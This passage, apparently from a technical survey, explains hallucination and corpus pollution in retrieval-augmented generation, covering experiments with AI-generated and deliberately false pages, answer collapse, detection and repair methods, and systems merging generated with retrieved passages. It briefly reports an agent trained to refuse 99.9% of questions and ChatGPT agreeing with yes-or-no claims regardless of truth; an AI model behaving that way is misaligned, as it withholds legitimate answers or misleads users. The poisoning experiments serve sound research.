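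Generated text displaced human-written text in the retrieved results even as the generators improved. In a version that used BM25 and introduced stronger models in later rounds, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, while the share of human-written text in the top five results fell from 77.7% to 5.8%.

The researchers also started the loop with deliberately false documents, each written to support a wrong answer that GPT-3.5 had invented. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the models then gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. Later rounds corrected only a few of these errors.

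### Generated pages among web search results

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier, and they wrote their first documents from memory. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the search company Naver, tested newer models that wrote from existing pages. They collected ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 more pages per query. For each one, it combined a random selection of the real pages and included their distinctive keywords, as a website might do to attract search traffic.

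In each of 20 rounds, the researchers added one generated page per query, until generated pages made up 67% of the total. They repeated the experiment with deliberately false pages. To make these, a model wrote an attention-grabbing draft without seeing the real pages, then replaced facts with plausible errors. Either BM25 or GPT-5-nano ranked the pages, and GPT-5-nano answered from the top ten. The table gives the results after the last round.

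| Ranking method and pages added | Share of first ten results | Share of citations | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, ordinary generated pages | 81.0% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5-nano, ordinary generated pages | 80.0% | 81.7% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| BM25, deliberately false pages | 19.0% | 0.5% | 68.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, deliberately false pages | 0.1% | 0.0% | 68.4% | 67.9% |

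The ordinary generated pages took over most of the results without lowering accuracy much. This is less surprising given their quality. GPT-5-mini, a larger model that acted as judge, rated 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the real pages. If the retrieved pages were typical of their kind, the correct share of BM25's first ten results rose from about 52% to 64%:

0.19 × 51.7 + 0.81 × 66.8 ≈ 64

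Yet the answers did not improve, possibly because the new pages drew on the same ten sources and so added little on questions where those sources were wrong.

Much of the drop in accuracy that Yu, Kim and Kim attribute to false pages may be due to chance. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points with BM25, but when GPT-5-nano did the ranking, it varied between 66.6% and 69.0% over the reported rounds even though almost no false pages reached the results. The answering model also hardly ever cited a false page.

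The experiment also does not show that GPT-5-nano can recognise false claims when it ranks pages. It may have rejected the false pages because of their attention-grabbing style or because they lacked the keywords of the real ones. The judge rated 38.4% of the false pages correct, so they were not consistently false.

### Answers that become the same

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, studied what happens when a model retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers. They work at Graphite Growth, a marketing company, and most of their questions ask for recommendations, such as the best streamers on the video platform Twitch. In the most realistic of their three designs, a simulation ran as follows:

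1. Collect at least five web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question.
2. Have the model answer the question ten times from excerpts of these pages.
3. Have it expand one answer into an online article without changing the substance.
4. Add the article to the pages, search them again for the most relevant excerpts, and repeat for up to 30 rounds.

The other designs replaced the original pages with the model's own articles, either one at a time or all at once.

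At the start, all ten answers about Twitch mentioned Kai Cenat, and five mentioned xQc. After five rounds in which the model's articles replaced the original pages one by one, each streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was now in every answer, while Ninja, who had often appeared before, was no longer mentioned. When the researchers repeated the simulation, different streamers remained in the answers.

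Druck and Smith call a set of ten answers collapsed if all of them name the same things or, for questions that do not ask for a list, if every pair they checked says the same thing in different words. Of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended with collapsed answers. Their published rates imply that about 8% already met the definition before any articles were added. Answers did not collapse in a control test without self-written articles.

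The models cited their own articles far more often than other pages. After the first replacement, the citation rate was 38.9% for self-written articles, 9.4% for original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated, and 7.4% for human-written ones. The self-written articles also answered the question more directly, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only pages that GPT-5.2 gave full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. Among those pages, the rate was 38.2% for 75 self-written articles and 13.3% for 118 original pages.

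This makes quality unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it does not prove that models favour their own writing. Each article summarises an answer drawn from all the pages, so it may support more of the next answer than any single page does. The researchers did not test whether a model would cite another model's article just as often.

The experiment measures lost variety, not falsehood. Druck and Smith left out factual questions with one right answer, where identical answers are desirable. A list of popular streamers can omit Ninja without being false. GPT-5.2 also rated the self-written articles and the original pages equally accurate.

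In June 2026, the detector classed 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for the study's questions as wholly or partly AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. The share was 45.8% for questions that compare things such as products or places, and 27.5% for the others. The simulations depend on generated pages coming from the model's own answers, but nobody knows how many of the pages ChatGPT cited came from its own answers.

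### When the loop spreads errors

Whether publishing generated text adds errors depends heavily on the sources the model was given. GPT-3.5 wrote its Covid-19 documents without sources and introduced false claims that the news collection did not contain. GPT-5-nano wrote from ten real pages, and its text was correct more often than those pages were. GPT-5-nano is also a newer model, so the sources may not account for all of the difference.

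Errors also spread more easily when few other pages cover the subject. Thousands of accurate pages cover a famous person, but there may be only a handful about John P. Hale's education. Since models hallucinate more about obscure subjects, false pages are most likely where there are few accurate pages to contradict them. The models that accepted Luo and colleagues' false articles had no other passages to compare them with. In the Naver experiment, most of the retrieved pages were real even after the researchers added the false ones, and the model almost never cited a false page.

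If the generated pages are mostly accurate and the question has several good answers, the loop mainly narrows the range of sources. This can still cause errors when a fact changes, such as the club a footballer plays for, because a new, accurate page has to compete with many copies of the old answer. None of these simulations changed a fact or added new human-written pages, so they can't show how quickly errors would be corrected on the real web.

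### Filtering out generated text

Chen and colleagues tried removing generated pages from the search results with a detector of AI-generated text. After ten rounds, more than 30% of the first five results on Natural Questions were still human-written, but accuracy fell on all four datasets, and by more than 14% on TriviaQA. The detector probably also removed some useful human documents. A second filter, which dropped documents whose wording overlapped too much with the others, maintained or improved accuracy but preserved little human text.

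Detectors also do worse on kinds of generated text they were not trained on. Pan and colleagues measured how often their detector rated a generated passage as more suspicious than a human one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 91% to 99.7% when the detector had trained on passages like those in the test, but only 51% to 65% when it had trained on other generated text.

They also divided the retrieved passages among five readers and took a majority vote. With deliberately false documents in the collection, EM was 3 to 5 points higher with the vote than without it. However, the vote was tested on only 300 questions, while the scores without it match those for all 1,500, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.

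Even a perfect detector would remove text because a model wrote it, not because it is false. In the Naver experiment, it would have deleted generated pages that were correct more often than the real ones. It would also miss the student's article about Hale if the student had rewritten the model's answer by hand. Druck and Smith point out that human-written articles based on a model's answer could narrow the range of sources in the same way.

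## Preventing and detecting false claims before the passage is read

A false claim is easiest to deal with while it is in a single passage that no reader has used. Developers can try to stop the generator from writing such claims, or find and remove them before the passage goes to the reader.

### Shorter passages, or none

A shorter passage is less likely to contain an error. In the earlier example, where claims are independent and each is 97% likely to be true, cutting a passage from ten claims to five raises the chance that it contains no errors from 74% to 86%. But shortening a passage does little to make each claim more reliable. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, cut Llama 2 70B's biographies of people to ten sentences. The share of claims that a fact-checking model judged to be supported rose only from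 41.3% to 42.7%. The shorter biographies contained fewer false claims in total, but the claim that answers a particular question was about as likely to be false as before.

In *QPaug*, Kim, Park and Baek (2024) prompted the generator to write a passage only if it had accurate information, and otherwise to write "NONE". Their hybrid system gives the reader nine retrieved passages, followed by the generated one under the label "Your knowledge".

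In the paper's examples, the instruction worked only some of the time. Asked where the father of the Scottish architect James Adam died, the generator wrote "NONE", and the reader found the answer, Edinburgh, in a retrieved passage. Asked about the director of the film *Playing It Wild*, the generator wrote an apology for having no real-time information, which went to the reader as if it were a passage. Asked where the father of the bridge engineer Oleg Kerensky died, the generator invented a father who was also an engineer and had died in Paris. The real father, the Russian prime minister Alexander Kerensky, died in New York, and the reader found the correct answer in a retrieved passage.

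Kim, Park and Baek do not report how often the generator declined by writing "NONE". With GPT-4, adding the generated passage raised the F1 score, which measures overlap between the reader's answers and the accepted ones, from 43.7 to 47.2 on Natural Questions and from 32.6 to 45.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They did not test the same prompt without the option to decline, so that option may not have contributed to these gains.

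Kim, Gal and colleagues' work on confabulations, the confident errors that no rewording corrects, provides better evidence. Confabulations made up 36% of the failed questions for two small open models when every instruction asked only for an answer. When one of the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share of questions on which the model admitted uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. However, a question counted as an admission if the model admitted uncertainty under any one wording, so the model may still have given a false answer under the others.

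### Voting over several passages

*Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced RECITE, in which a model writes out relevant passages from memory before answering. The model is given a few example questions with suitable passages, then writes 20 passages for the new question with some randomness. The final answer is chosen by vote, as in Su and colleagues' system. Sun and colleagues also recorded where errors arose for two open models from 2022 on 1,024 TriviaQA questions, as the table shows.

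| Outcome | UL2 (20B) | OPT (30B) |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer won the vote | 53.4% | 49.0% |
| The right answer came up but lost the vote | 19.8% | 20.1% |
| A passage contained the right answer, but the model never gave it | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| No passage contained the right answer | 21.1% | 22.3% |

A perfect rule for choosing among the 20 answers would have raised UL2's score from 53.4% to 73.2%. No such rule could have helped with the last row, because all 20 passages came from the same memory and none contained the answer.

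More randomness makes the passages more varied but also makes wrong facts more likely. To avoid this trade-off, Sun and colleagues trained Google's PaLM model to write a location first (a Wikipedia article's title, a section heading and a paragraph number). They used randomness only for the locations, and the model then wrote each passage with its most probable words. PaLM's EM on Natural Questions was 25.8 without passages, 28.7 with ordinary recitation and 32.2 when it wrote locations first. This last method also replaced the vote with a single prompt containing all the passages, so the varied locations may not account for the whole gain.

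### Having the generator question itself

Chain-of-Verification, the method of Dhuliawala and colleagues, has a model check its own draft:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

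For example, when asked to name politicians born in New York, the model listed Hillary Clinton in its draft. It then answered a separate question about her birthplace with "Chicago" and left her out of the final list.

The third step relies on Zhang and colleagues' finding that models reject their own false claims in a new conversation. On list questions, only about 17% of the entries in Llama 65B's drafts were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. Hiding the draft from the model raised the share of supported claims in the final biographies from 60.8% to 63.7%. Adding an explicit comparison of each answer with the draft raised the share further, to 71.4%.

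Without any checking, the figure was 55.9%. The biographies also became shorter, with an average of 12.3 claims instead of 16.6. Multiplying these averages gives a rough idea of what changed:

before: 16.6 × 0.559 ≈ 9.3 supported claims and 7.3 unsupported

after: 12.3 × 0.714 ≈ 8.8 supported claims and 3.5 unsupported

The method therefore removed about half of the unsupported claims and few of the supported ones. It was less selective with lists. A version that answered all the questions in one prompt reduced wrong entries from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but it also reduced correct entries from 0.59 to 0.38.

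For the *Stranger Things* passage, a good question would be what happens to Will Byers in the first episode. A model that has learned the plot would probably answer that he disappears, which exposes the error. Asking whether he dies would be riskier, because Dhuliawala and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. If the model has firmly learned that Will dies, either question will produce the same error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a version that answers the questions from retrieved documents, searches again when its confidence is low, and flags any claim it cannot verify.

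### Training models to decline

Developers can also reward a model for declining to answer instead of guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" r points, answering has the higher expected score only when the model's chance of being right is greater than r. With r = 0, any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice, as on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised. *KARL* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with this kind of reward, and the model stopped declining altogether.

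A small fixed reward for declining can cause the opposite problem. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a search agent that received just 0.05 points for refusing ended up refusing 99.9% of the time. One possible reason is that an untrained agent is right on less than 5% of its attempts at many questions, so refusing pays better at first. The agent may then be unable to recover. Training of this kind usually compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average:

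advantage of response i = r_i − average of r over the group

If every response is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the model stops learning. *KARL* reports this failure too, and addresses it by training in two stages, first exploring which questions the model can answer and then teaching it when to decline. *TIAR* (2026) instead adjusts the reward to the difficulty of each question.

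Ordinary training on examples gave a milder result. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, when refusals made up 10% of the training examples, the agent refused 10.9% of test questions, and its accuracy fell only from 53.0% to 52.5%. Wrong answers fell from 47% of all questions to about 37%. But tripling the share of refusals left the refusal rate almost unchanged, at 10.7%, so this method gives a developer little control over how often the agent refuses.

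These experiments trained models to answer questions, whereas a generator has to leave out one doubtful claim and still write the rest of the passage. *Abstain-R1* (2026) comes closest to this by rewarding a model for explaining what information is missing when it declines to answer. On questions without a reliable answer, its 3-billion-parameter model performed about as well as much larger ones, including DeepSeek-R1. A note that the generator does not know who dies in the episode would be more useful than an empty passage, because the reader could see what is missing.

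### Disagreement between samples

If a generator is guessing, it may guess differently next time. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, looks for such changes without using any outside source. The generator writes N extra passages from the same prompt, and a natural language inference model estimates how likely each one is to contradict sentence s_i of the original. The score is the average:

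score(s_i) = (1/N) · Σ_n P(passage n contradicts s_i)

Suppose six of ten extra passages about *Stranger Things* describe Will as missing, and the model gives each a 0.9 probability of contradicting the claim that he died. The other four repeat the claim and get 0.1. The score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, which would probably be high enough to flag the sentence. A passage that only named Benny as a victim might not count as a contradiction, since two characters can die in one episode.

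Semantic entropy avoids this difficulty by sampling answers to a question and grouping those with the same meaning. With p(c) as the share of the probability that falls in group c,

semantic entropy = −Σ_c p(c) · ln p(c)

In the earlier made-up example, the generator had a 40% chance of writing a document in which Will dies, and chances of 35% and 25% of writing two in which Benny dies. Treating these as three different texts gives an entropy of 1.08. The two Benny documents give the same answer, so the correct calculation has only two groups:

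−(0.4 · ln 0.4 + 0.6 · ln 0.6) ≈ 0.37 + 0.31 = 0.67

The entropy of 0.67 is close to the maximum for two groups, 0.69, so the generator is very uncertain, and a developer would probably discard the passage. But the entropy would be the same if the generator had written about Benny, because it measures uncertainty about the question and does not show whether this passage is wrong.

If the generator named Will every time, the entropy would be zero and the passage would pass the check. SelfCheckGPT would also miss the error, because no extra passage would contradict it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) lists confident errors as a common weakness of detectors based on uncertainty.

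Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Ten samples require generating about ten times as much text, and comparing them all means checking 45 pairs. To cover a passage with many claims, semantic entropy needs a separate question for each claim.

A model's confabulations can vary from one sample to the next. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, an error that repeated sampling would easily expose. This may be why the seven detectors tested by Kim, Gal and colleagues, which all use some form of uncertainty, missed about the same share of confabulations (34.2%) as of semantic illusions (35.6%). They missed more (50.4%) of the confabulations that remained when the model was told it could answer "I don't know". Results varied widely between detectors, and few errors were in this last group. Still, if a developer already lets the model answer "I don't know", the remaining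 errors are likely to be the ones these detectors miss most often.

### Checking claims one at a time

A fact-checker does not need the generator to be uncertain, because it compares the text with outside evidence. FActScore, a 2023 method for evaluating long answers, splits a text into short claims, retrieves Wikipedia passages for each and has a language model decide whether they support it. The score is the share of supported claims:

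FActScore = (number of supported claims) / (number of claims)

The *Stranger Things* passage makes three claims: that Will dies in the first episode, that the Demogorgon kills him, and that the Demogorgon comes from the Upside Down. Only the last is true, so the passage should score 1/3. CONNER's factuality score would instead be the score of the worst sentence. A developer deciding what to remove needs the verdict on each claim more than either score.

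SAFE, a later system from Google DeepMind, follows the same approach but has a language model write Google Search queries for each claim. Google Search covers more subjects than Wikipedia, but the results may include false or AI-generated pages.

Claim checking is the most likely of these methods to catch the Will Byers error if the generator repeats the error consistently, but the checker has to find the right evidence. Yu and colleagues note that Will's death is faked in the first season. A checker that retrieved a sentence about the faked death but not the later explanation might mark the false claim as supported.

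Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how well a recent checker works. They used RAGTruth, a set of model-written answers based on supplied documents, in which human annotators have marked the unsupported text. Qwen2.5-32B read each claim with its source document and judged whether the document supported it. The software turned its probabilities for the words "Yes" and "No" into a score:

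P(support) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The checker flagged claims that scored below 0.5. It caught 85.8% of the claims that the annotators had marked, but only 40.1% of the claims it flagged were among them. It wrongly flagged 1,549 of 5,715 unmarked claims, or about 27%. (These numbers are approximate because the researchers had to match the software's claims to the annotators' markings.)

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a mostly accurate passage. If the checker had the same error rates on 1,000 claims, 30 of them false, it would catch about 26 of the false claims but also flag about 263 true ones, so only one flagged claim in 11 would be false. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised precision on RAGTruth only to 46.4%, and the share of marked claims caught fell to 78.9%. The method also needs a model call for every claim, and a search when no source document is available.

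### Classifiers on internal activations

While a model writes, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, or hidden states. These may contain signs of doubt that do not appear in the text. To use them, researchers collect passages with true and false claims, record the activations for each claim, and train a small classifier. A linear probe, the simplest kind, calculates

P(false) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

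where h is the list of activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. This takes very little computation, since the model produces the activations anyway. But the developer needs access to the model's internals, which companies usually do not provide for closed models, and a probe trained on one model does not transfer directly to another.

Of the uncertainty signals that Kim, Gal and colleagues compared, internal ones were the best at detecting confabulations, and they detected confabulations better than semantic illusions. A probe might therefore catch the Will Byers error even if the generator wrote it every time, provided that the generator's activations differed from those for a fact it had learned well. If the generator had learned the false claim from many web pages, the activations might not differ. The experiments tested only answers to short questions from Llama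 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, so the results may not carry over to whole passages or larger models.

### When the answer is faithful to a false passage

Most detectors built for RAG compare the answer with the passage but do not check the passage itself, so an answer copied from a fabricated passage passes.

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested a detector that measures how much an answer depends on its passage. A language model calculates the probability of each word in the finished answer twice, once with the passage c and once without it. For a sentence y, the score is the average difference over its words:

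gap(y) = average of [log p(word | c) − log p(word | no passage)]

A large gap suggests that the sentence came from the passage. The detector flags sentences with a small gap, which suggests that the model made them up or remembered them.

In a hypothetical case, a model gives the false answer "Will Byers" a probability of 0.9 with the false passage and 0.3 without it. If the name is treated as one word, the gap is ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10, so the answer looks well supported. The right answer, "Benny Hammond", has a probability of 0.05 with the passage and 0.3 without it, so its gap is ln(0.05/0.3) = −1.79. The detector would approve the false answer and flag the true one. Bouke states that the method tests whether the supplied evidence supports a statement, not whether the statement is true.

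The detector works moderately well for its intended purpose and uses little computation. On RAGTruth, it rated an unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a supported one in 71.7% to 74.5% of random pairs, depending on which of six models did the scoring. Guessing would achieve 50%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, it used about one forty-seventh of the computation of a language-model judge, but the judge was more accurate.

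The method was weakest on short factual questions, because the scoring model could often answer from memory. The same problem could arise if a generator scored answers based on its own passages. It might give "Will Byers" a high probability even without the passage, so the gap between the probabilities with and without the passage would be small for both true and false claims.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, take a different route to the same comparison. For each word in an answer, their software works backwards through the model's calculations to estimate how much every earlier word contributed. It combines these estimates into links between fragments of text, ignoring words that carry little meaning. A small classifier then reads each fragment of the answer together with the fragments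 it drew on most, and decides whether they fit. The software flags the whole answer if

(fragments judged unsupported) / (all fragments) > α

where α is a threshold that the developer sets.

Hu and colleagues found that hallucinated fragments depended more on the earlier part of the answer and less on the supplied passage. The answer "Will Byers" would probably show the opposite pattern, with a strong link to the sentence in which Will dies. The classifier would accept the answer because it agrees with the passage. This detector traces the answer's source in more detail than Bouke's does, but neither checks the passage against other sources, so both can miss false claims in it.

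To test for factuality, a developer has to treat the generated passage as the text under suspicion and compare it with independent documents.

### Deleting or rewriting flagged claims

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair false claims, using 916 answers from RAGTruth that a detector had flagged. The answers contained 7,926 claims, and 3,014 of these scored below 0.5 with the checker described earlier. The three repairs were deleting those claims, replacing them with text from the source, and having a model rewrite them.

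In one answer, a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

If a rewrite failed a second check, the system tried text from the source instead, and deleted the claim if that also failed. Only 913 rewrites passed, and the system deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 flagged claims, so "rewriting" in this experiment included many deletions.

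Three language models checked whether each answer still contained anything unsupported. The table gives the percentage of answers in which they found something. Some figures are calculated from the published rates and differences.

| Judge | Original | Deletion | Source text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
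| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |

Rewriting reduced the share of faulty answers by 28.4 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, but by only 1.5 points with Gemma. Deletion reduced it by 4.3 to 39.2 points across the judges. All the judges read the same answers with the same instructions, so the size of the improvement depended mainly on which model judged the answers.

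The human annotations suggest that all three judges were too strict. Annotators had found no unsupported text in 176 of the original answers, but Qwen flagged 74.4% of these, Llama 78.4% and Gemma 97.7%. Because Gemma flagged almost everything, its results could show little effect from repairs. The judges also labelled an answer faulty if they found even one problem, so correcting four out of five unsupported claims would count as no improvement. Qwen may have shown larger reductions partly because it had also selected the claims to repair.

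The judges did agree that deletion left the fewest faulty answers and rewriting left the most. This ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages, but it doesn't prove that deletion is best for users. A system that deleted every sentence would get a perfect score, and nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still useful. The repairs also changed 83.5% of the answers in which annotators had found nothing wrong.

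Keeping more text can also do harm. In a restaurant review, the system replaced an unsupported claim about the ambience with a sentence about the menu. The source supported the new sentence, but the sentence no longer described the ambience. The measure of retained text still counted it as kept.

Deleting a false claim from a passage that a model wrote from memory has a practical advantage over rewriting it because deletion does not require the correct fact. Removing the two false claims about Will would leave only a sentence about where the monster comes from. The reader would then need its parametric knowledge or retrieved passages to name the victim. Rewriting could supply Benny's name only if the system had found a document containing it.

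## Checking generated passages against retrieved ones

When a check removes a false claim from a generated passage, a hybrid system can supply the correct fact from a retrieved one. Generated passages usually address the question directly but are more often false than retrieved passages, which may not contain the answer. In several experiments, reader models given both tended to follow the generated passage when the two disagreed. Some systems therefore compare the passages before the reader answers, and others train the reader to handle conflicts.

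### COMBO's assumptions

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA*, introduced COMBO, which pairs each generated passage with a retrieved one. It relies on two assumptions:

- Retrieved passages are factual, whether or not they are relevant.
- Generated passages contain a plausible answer to the question, whether or not it is true.

The researchers tested the assumption about generated passages by reading 100 that InstructGPT had written for Natural Questions. Of these, 94 contained a plausible answer, but 51% of those answers were wrong. The researchers did not test the assumption about retrieved passages, which earlier work on Wikipedia had also made.

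If both assumptions hold, an answer that appears in both kinds of passage is probably right. One question was who plays Charlotte in season 4 of the American horror series *The Strain*. A retrieved passage about the actor Rhona Mitra listed her as Charlotte, but the generated passage named Alexandra Breckenridge. A reader given both kinds of passage without COMBO's pairing answered "Alexandra Breckenridge".

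COMBO calls a generated passage g and a retrieved passage r compatible if both contain evidence for the right answer. The probability of this has two factors:

P(g and r both support the answer) = P(r supports it) × P(g supports it | r supports it)

P(r supports it) is the evidentiality score, and the other factor is the consistency score. The calculation starts with the retrieved passage because nearly every generated passage looks relevant. A classifier can't easily detect that the Breckenridge passage is false from that passage alone, but it can compare the passage with Mitra's biography.

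### Labels from removed passages

COMBO uses a small classifier for each score. No dataset had suitable labels for training these classifiers, so the researchers created labels by removing passages from a reader model's input and recording whether its answer changed.

For evidentiality, the reader started with ten retrieved passages. If it was right with all ten but wrong without one of them, that passage counted as evidence. If it was wrong with all ten but right without one of them, that passage counted as non-evidential. For consistency, the researchers compared four inputs:

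| Reader's input | Answer if g and r are consistent | Answer if g and r conflict |
|---|---|---|
| All retrieved passages | Right | Right |
| All retrieved passages except r | Wrong | Wrong |
| All retrieved passages, plus g | Right | Wrong |
| All retrieved passages except r, plus g | Right | Wrong |

A generated passage can replace the retrieved one only when the two are consistent. When they conflict, adding the generated passage turns a right answer into a wrong one.

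Labelling passages by whether removing them changes the answer needs no human annotators, but it misses many useful passages. If two retrieved passages name Rhona Mitra, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so neither gets a label. The classifiers learn mainly from questions with little evidence. When the researchers checked 150 pairs by hand, 78% of the classifiers' labels (compatible, conflicting or non-evidential) were correct.

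### Matching the passages

COMBO does not multiply the two scores directly when it matches passages. It uses the consistency score if evidentiality is above 0.5, and zero otherwise:

score(g, r) = P(g supports it | r supports it) if P(r supports it) > 0.5, otherwise 0

In a made-up version of the *Strain* example, one generated passage names Breckenridge and another names Mitra. The retriever has found Mitra's biography (evidentiality 0.9) and a general page on the series that does not mention Charlotte (evidentiality 0.3). The table gives the consistency scores before the cutoff.

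| | Mitra's biography | Page on the series |
|---|---|---|
| Passage naming Breckenridge | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Passage naming Mitra | 0.80 | 0.95 |

There are two ways to pair these passages. Pairing the biography with the Breckenridge passage gives a total of 0.20 + 0.95 = 1.15, and pairing it with the Mitra passage gives 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10. Without the cutoff, the system would match the biography with the false Breckenridge passage. The consistency scores for the page on the series mean little, because that page has no answer to compare. The cutoff changes both scores to zero, so the totals become 0.20 and 0.80, and the system matches the biography with the Mitra passage, which agrees with it.

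Ten generated passages can be paired one-to-one with ten retrieved passages in 3,628,800 ways. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total score without trying them all. The software then sorts the pairs by score and gives them to a reader model trained on such pairs.

COMBO keeps the conflicting passages, so Breckenridge's name remains in the reader model's input. It always puts the generated passage before the retrieved one, so the reader can learn during training to favor the later passage. This ordering helped more than any other part of the design in the researchers' tests. Removing it lowered exact match (EM) on the Natural Questions development set from 52.3 to 50.8, while replacing the Hungarian algorithm with a simpler matching rule lowered it only to 51.6.

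### What COMBO gained

The table gives exact match (EM) scores for a trained reader with 770 million parameters. "Direct merging" means giving the reader all the passages separately, as GenRead's hybrid version did.

| Passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved only | 46.7 | 61.9 | 48.1 | 59.9 |
| Generated only | 40.3 | 67.8 | 51.5 | 42.6 |
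| Both, direct merging | 52.7 | 74.2 | 51.1 | 61.6 |
| Both, in random pairs | 53.3 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Both, matched by COMBO | 54.2 | 74.6 | 53.0 | 61.6 |

COMBO's largest gain over direct merging was 1.9 points, on WebQuestions. Random pairs accounted for 0.5 points of this. The remaining 1.4 points may be partly due to chance, because the results for random pairs had a standard deviation of 1.55 over three runs.

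COMBO did not improve on direct merging for HotpotQA's multi-page questions. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues point out that a false passage can still lead to the right answer for some of them. For instance, a slightly wrong birth year may not change the answer to which of two people is younger.

COMBO helped most when the retrieved and generated passages often disagreed. For 1.6% of the Natural Questions development set, at least half of the possible pairs had the accepted answer in the retrieved passage but not in the generated one. COMBO scored 61.0 on these questions, compared with 56.6 for direct merging. But retrieved passages alone scored 61.8, so leaving out the generated passages would have been slightly better.

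### How Astute RAG works

COMBO needs two trained classifiers and a trained reader. Astute RAG, which Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Astute RAG*, uses only prompts, so it also works with models that a developer can't retrain. It has three steps:

1. The model writes passages from memory, up to a set limit. The prompt tells it to write "I don't know" if the information is uncertain, much like QPaug's option to write "NONE".
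2. The software labels every passage as the model's own memory or external retrieval. The model then groups passages that agree, separates those that conflict and leaves out irrelevant ones.
3. The model proposes an answer for each group, with a confidence score, and selects the answer with the best support.

The grouping step can run several times, but in the main experiments the researchers combined it with the final step in a single prompt and limited the model to one generated passage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an average of 0.69 passages per question, so it wrote none for about 31% of questions. The researchers do not report how often it would have been wrong on those questions.

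In one example, the question was who plays David in the film *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The generated passage and one retrieved passage named Zachary Levi. Four other retrieved passages named Jason Lee, the correct answer. The model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, and answered Lee.

This example contradicts the reasoning behind COMBO, because both kinds of source supported the wrong answer and only one kind supported the right answer. Counting the retrieved passages for each answer gave a better result here, though it would not if the four passages had copied one another.

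### How often memory and retrieval disagreed

Wang, Wan and colleagues collected 1,042 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, BioASQ and PopQA, and paired each question with ten passages from Google Search. About 70% of the passages did not directly contain the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question with and without the passages.

For 19.2% of the questions, only one of the two answers was right. It was the answer from memory in 47.4% of these cases and the answer from the retrieved passages in 52.6%. Always trusting the same source would therefore give the wrong answer in about half of them.

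These figures also give the most that a system could gain by choosing perfectly between the two answers. Claude answered 54.5% of the questions correctly from memory, so the share that it answered correctly both ways was

54.5 − 0.474 × 19.2 ≈ 45.4%

Adding all the conflicts gives 45.4 + 19.2 = 64.6%. Astute RAG reached 61.7% and answered about 80% of the conflicts correctly. It also correctly answered a few questions that Claude had got wrong both ways, apparently by combining partly correct information.

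The table compares accuracy for the four models, all from 2024. In "Both, no grouping", the model receives generated and retrieved passages without Astute RAG's comparison step.

| Model | No passages | Retrieved only | Both, no grouping | Best rival method | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3% | 53.7% | 54.7% | 57.6% | 59.2% |
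| Mistral Large | 51.1% | 54.7% | 52.7% | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 40.2% | 48.3% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 51.3% |

Adding a generated passage without grouping lowered accuracy for Claude and Mistral Large. Astute RAG did much better than this with all four models, but it beat the best competing method by 2.9 points with Claude and only 0.1 with Mistral Nemo. With Mistral Large, the closest competing method samples several responses and uses about three times as much text.

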